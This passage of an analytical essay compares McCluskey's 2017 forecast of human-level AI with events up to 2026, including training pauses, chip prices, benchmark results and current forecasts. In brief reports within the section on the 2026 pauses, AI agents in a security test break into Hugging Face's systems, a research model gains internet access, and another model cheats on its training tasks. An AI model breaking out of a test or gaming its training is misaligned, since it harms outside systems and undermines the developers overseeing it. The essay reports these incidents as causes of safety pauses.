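Both analyses start with AI that can already do AI research as well as people, so they describe what might happen near the end of McCluskey's search or after it. Having AI do much of the research earlier would mainly shorten the time for analysis and redesign. Trading efficiency for speed in the same way would shorten the training. Neither change would reduce the number of rounds unless automated researchers also learned more from each trial.

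### The pauses of 2026

Davidson and Houlden assumed that developers would not pause to understand new systems, make them safe or assess legal risks. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed large runs for safety and security reasons. Neither the formula for growing capacity nor McCluskey's estimate allows for such delays.

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when AI agents in one of its security tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the largest run on 28 August but was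 still holding back some smaller experiments.

The company stopped again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it resumed training its most capable models on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

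Anthropic also interrupted parts of its training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company froze all changes to the environments in which its models practise tasks. The freeze lasted about a month, while engineers repaired faulty environments and rebuilt the software around them. In the summer, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. An earlier problem, in February, caused a much shorter delay. One of its models had begun to cheat on its tasks during training, and the company resumed from a copy made three days earlier.

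The delay closest to a pause between full-scale trials came in November, when Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused the delay.

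The delay from such a pause depends on whether computing power or serial depth limits the search. Suppose a developer whose capacity triples every year stops all computing for six weeks, three years before its search would have ended. By the end of those three years it has 27 times as much capacity, so if computing power is the limit, it can make up the lost work in less than two days. If serial depth is the limit, because each trial depends on the last, the search ends six weeks later, unless researchers can use the pause for analysis or redesign they would have needed anyway.

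Pausing a large run also doesn't leave all the machines idle. OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, on 7 August. In the week that followed, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning analysed in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Anthropic's smaller-scale research also continued during its delay and was expected to make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A developer can therefore lose weeks on a full-scale trial while doing nearly as much computing as before.

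New safeguards also take computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models being monitored. If monitoring also added 20% to the computing needed for each trial, a long search would take about two months longer with capacity tripling every year, or nine and a half months longer with capacity growing tenfold every decade.

A waiting period in every round would add more time to a search with many rounds. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), and Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Over ten rounds, 14-day waits would add 20 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add 1.6 to 2.5 years. These are upper limits, because people and older models can work on the next design during the wait.

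One company's pause may not delay the first success if its competitors continue. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A competitor that close behind could run the next trial instead.

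## How the 2017 forecast compares with events since

Some of McCluskey's forecasts can now be checked, but the main one can't yet. His gap of 10 to 30 years ends between 2027 and 2047 if counted from 2017, and a different start date would shift that range.

### Hardware prices and demand

The price of computing fell faster than the tenfold per decade that McCluskey forecast. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts the fall at around 30% a year over the last ten years, or tenfold every six and a half years. But by July 2026, an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50% more to rent than in the previous December and slightly more than two years earlier.

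McCluskey's demand forecast was much further off. His median forecast was that shipments would grow about 15% a year, but according to Wiblin, the world's available computing power triples every year. With prices falling 30% a year, that implies spending on chips roughly doubles annually.

The two errors partly offset each other. McCluskey expected prices to fall as manufacturers gained experience. In his forecast, shipments double about every five years, and prices fall tenfold with every two doublings. If spending is a fair proxy for shipments, recent growth should have cut prices tenfold every two years. Experience therefore seems to have lowered prices much less than he assumed, and prices fell faster than he forecast only because of the unexpected boom.

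He also misjudged where demand for chips would come from, thinking driverless cars might greatly increase sales in the early 2020s. In 2018 he gave a 60% chance that self-driving trucks would replace at least 5% of American truck drivers within five years, and the same chance that an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car for under $100,000. Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023) records both as poor forecasts.

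In the same post, McCluskey graded his forecast that Nvidia's 2022 revenue would be between $14 billion and $24 billion. Actual revenue was about $26.9 billion, or $2.9 billion above the top of his range. He blamed inflation, which reached 20% over the five years, while he had expected less than 10%. The extra inflation accounts for most or all of the miss, since at 10% inflation the same sales would have brought in about $24.7 billion.

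Developers can afford parallel trials sooner than he expected because he misjudged demand, so by his own reasoning 10 to 30 years looks too long.

### Childhoods and the five-year bound

McCluskey correctly guessed that AI would come to depend less on human-labelled data, since language models learn mainly from ordinary text. His expectation that developers would raise a system somewhat like a child is harder to judge. Developers do train a model for months and then let it practise in simulated environments, which has something in common with play. But the model trains on far more text than a person could read, and many copies of it practise at once.

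In October 2025, according to Wiblin, people in the industry were debating whether AI would have to grow up as animals do, or keep learning as it worked, before it could do significant jobs. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin knew of no progress on either requirement and credits the improvement to more data, more computing and reinforcement learning, so developers did not need to give AI anything much like an animal's childhood, at least for programming.

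Human-level AI did not arrive by 2022, so McCluskey's lower bound of about five years held, though this was an easy test. He set the bound because he thought researchers would see human-level AI coming if it were closer. Some now say they do, so his reasoning would not support a five-year lower bound today. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, whose author was sceptical of that timeline.

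His forecast that the yearly probability would peak in the mid to late 2030s is still untested.

### McCluskey's revised view

McCluskey now expects advanced AI earlier than that peak. In Bayesian Investor's *AI 2027 Thoughts* (2025), he wrote that since mid-2024 he had expected a mildly superhuman programmer in around 2029. In *AI 2027*, the scenario he was reviewing, superintelligence arrives about a year after such a programmer. His own mean estimate for that gap was about three years, which puts superintelligence at roughly 2032.

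Bayesian Investor's later post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) comes closer to the question he asked in 2017. He expects robots to do general-purpose work as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade. This is a stricter test than adult-level intelligence, because the robot also needs a capable body. In his *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), he gives 2031 as his median date for a large labour-market shock if governments do not regulate. All these dates are 12 to 15 years after 2017, near the short end of his original gap.

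None of the three posts discusses the number of trials again, but the 2026 argument about robots implies that few remain. McCluskey says that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, from programs that each did one task to systems that can use what they learn on one task in others. He thinks robot software can now learn about as well as people and mainly needs more computing and data. Training may still be expensive, but he no longer thinks it has to wait for new insights.

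If he is right, developers had already found the basis for a good enough starting point around the time of his 2017 post. But his evidence for robots is thin. He cites two papers on robot dexterity, points to AI's rapid progress on software tasks, and asserts that this progress extends to physical work.

### AI in 2026 compared with an average adult

AI systems do far better on clearly specified tasks than on open-ended ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a human professional, then measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. This length doubled every seven months until mid-2024, and has doubled about every four months since. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, which is about the longest METR's tests can measure.

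Small gains in accuracy can greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds in 90%. This helps explain how programming agents could become useful suddenly without any new ability.

Wiblin gives several reasons not to read METR's figure as a general measure of competence. The tasks are mostly tidy programming problems, which AI developers can score automatically and have worked hardest on. The people in the comparison had never seen the software, and someone who knew it well might sometimes finish in a tenth of the time. Reliability also varies from task to task. METR's rule of thumb is that a model averaging 50% on a group of tasks always completes a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated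 attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

The gap is clearer in tests of other work:

| Test | Task | Result about a year earlier | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-defined computer tasks from 44 professions | Best models beat professionals about 40% of the time | Graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $1,000 at the end | About $10,000, compared with over $60,000 for a good human player |
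| AA-Briefcase | A month of work in fields such as product management | No result, as the test is new | The leading model completed everything in about 3% of tasks |

The GDPval scores are not strictly comparable, because people graded the original answers and AI systems graded the recent ones.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has also put models in charge of real businesses. At its café in Stockholm, the AI manager hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband. It also made up a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs, which the café had no way to cook. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance of a shop in San Francisco fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. The shop's AI manager handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term strategic planning.

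An average adult might also lose money on a café, and Wiblin notes that most new cafés close within a few years. The managers' mistakes are more telling, because a sensible employee would soon learn to avoid them. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued that businesses struggle to get humanlike work from language models mainly because the models lack continual learning. Wiblin likewise lists learning from few examples and coping with unfamiliar situations among the abilities in which models remain much weaker than people.

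By mid-2026, no trial had clearly met McCluskey's standard for success, although models had outperformed the average adult at much skilled work. Wiblin found no test that shows whether the gap between models' performance on tidy and messy work is closing.

### Current forecasts

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. None of the definitions in the table matches McCluskey's standard of an average adult. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* has perhaps the closest definition, which is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

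| Forecaster | What the forecast is for | Date | Position in the 2027 to 2047 window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | At the very start |
| Wiblin | Fully automated AI research and development | Plausible in 2028, possibly the mid-2030s | Inside |
| Bayesian Investor | Robots that match a typical person at general labour | Around 2030 | Inside |
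| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Median inside, about a quarter of the probability later |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 | Inside |

Cotra's original forecast of 2020 centred on the 2050s, outside the window.

Forecasters have also moved their dates back and forth. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though some forecasters used slightly different definitions. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures team moved theirs later, as did the community on the forecasting site Metaculus. Everyone who revised again between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. FutureSearch points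 out that a good forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, so these swings may partly be overreactions to recent news.

The AI Futures team has guessed that AI will need to handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development, according to Astral Codex Ten. If models could do 20-hour tasks in July 2026 and that length keeps doubling every four months, they will reach three 40-hour weeks in about May 2027 and three months in early 2028. But METR's tidy tasks may be a poor guide to real AI research, and the team's guess may correspond to a quite different length on METR's scale.

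Most of these dates fall within McCluskey's twenty-year window. Human-level AI arriving in 2030 would also fit, but it would not show that he was right about the number of trials, because a few generations of steadily improving models could take as long as hundreds of attempts with many running in parallel.

### Whether development consists of separate trials

McCluskey's count assumes that each trial either produces an adult-level system or fails. In commercial development, a model that falls short of adult level can still earn money, and developers use its data, its methods and the model itself to build the next one. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026. Wiblin estimates that the company charges more than twice what it costs to answer a customer's request, which leaves money for research and training. Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of the code the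 company adds to its software.

In his 2017 post on Bayesian Investor, McCluskey said he had "arbitrarily assumed" that human-level AI was an important threshold and suspected that this was not quite right.

The best reply is that developers still make large, separate attempts, even if each one is useful. Anthropic apparently trained Claude Mythos from scratch at a larger size than any earlier model, and it produced about six months' worth of progress in three months on the company's index of general ability. Over the next two months, progress returned to roughly its old rate, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin thinks the size of the new model explains the jump, and expects companies to start such runs every year or two, but he warns that this rests on two data points. Revenue also does not guarantee that the next model will have the abilities the last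 one lacked.

If the objection holds, it would not affect McCluskey's estimates of the cost and length of a trial, but "tens to thousands" would mean little, because developers would be improving on each generation rather than testing separate designs until one worked. A forecaster would have to estimate how many more generations are needed. Three more, at one to two years each, would take 3 to 6 years.

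### Whether one general learning method is enough

Robin, who commented on the 2017 post, suspected that developers would have to discover many things about how to learn particular skills. Another commenter, an investor in a company that builds networks of specialised AI systems, went further and argued that even people don't have general intelligence. In this investor's view, the brain develops specialised areas, and people achieve a lot by dividing work among themselves.

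Language models are the best evidence for McCluskey's side. One broad training method has produced systems that write software, answer legal questions and do tasks from dozens of professions, which fits his reply that systems would learn more of the specifics themselves. Their weakness at messy work supports Robin's side. Developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Wiblin says outsiders still do not know how much this improves other abilities. If the benefit is small, AI could become superhuman at programming but stay mediocre at management until developers find another way to train it.

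The objection would raise the number of trials, but the effect on the date depends on how many specifics there are. Suppose each takes ten full-scale trials of 2 human-equivalent years, and that all the trials can run in parallel:

| Separate discoveries | Trials | Capacity grows tenfold a decade | Capacity triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 20 years | 6 years |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 40 years | 10 years |

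These times start from a single human-equivalent machine. With 20 discoveries, McCluskey's estimate would hardly change. With 2,000, his range for the trials would be far too low, and at the slower growth rate the search would last until 2057. At either rate, the search could take longer if some discoveries had to come before others, or less time if one trial tested several at once.

### Whether a change of method would void the estimate

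Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, had more basic objections to Cotra's forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that he distrusted her comparisons with biology and expected a new approach to AI that would not fit a steady rate of improvement in algorithms. For example, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, but people could by 1920, and a trend in the efficiency of earlier machines would not have shown when that would change. The objection to biological comparisons also applies to McCluskey, who relied on them for both the cost of a trial and the start date.

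Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that no such change has happened so far, and that progress has mostly followed the trends researchers had measured, with more computing and better algorithms producing better models. The one important break he counts since Cotra's forecast came in 2024, when developers began letting models use much more computing while working on an answer. He thinks this was too small to be the change Yudkowsky had in mind.

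That judgement is debatable. Wiblin reports that progress on Epoch AI's broad index of abilities became two to three times as fast after the first of these reasoning models appeared. Forecasts based only on training also leave out the computing a model uses to answer. But developers built reasoning models on existing language models, so earlier estimates of training costs remained useful.

Yudkowsky predicted an earlier date than Cotra. He did not think uncertainty about methods was a reason to expect a long wait, because he expected people to look hard for new approaches if the existing one was going to take until the 2050s. Alexander gives him credit for this, although the existing approach has improved quickly and no new one has appeared.

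McCluskey's model allows for some changes of method, since his trials are partly a search for a better design. After a more radical change, his start date and his figure of 1 to 3 human-equivalent years per trial would no longer apply, but developers would still have to train systems, test them and learn from the failures. If they discovered a new method in 2032 and needed five rounds of one year each, they would finish in 2037. That is inside McCluskey's window, but the date would depend on when they made the discovery, which his calculation cannot predict.
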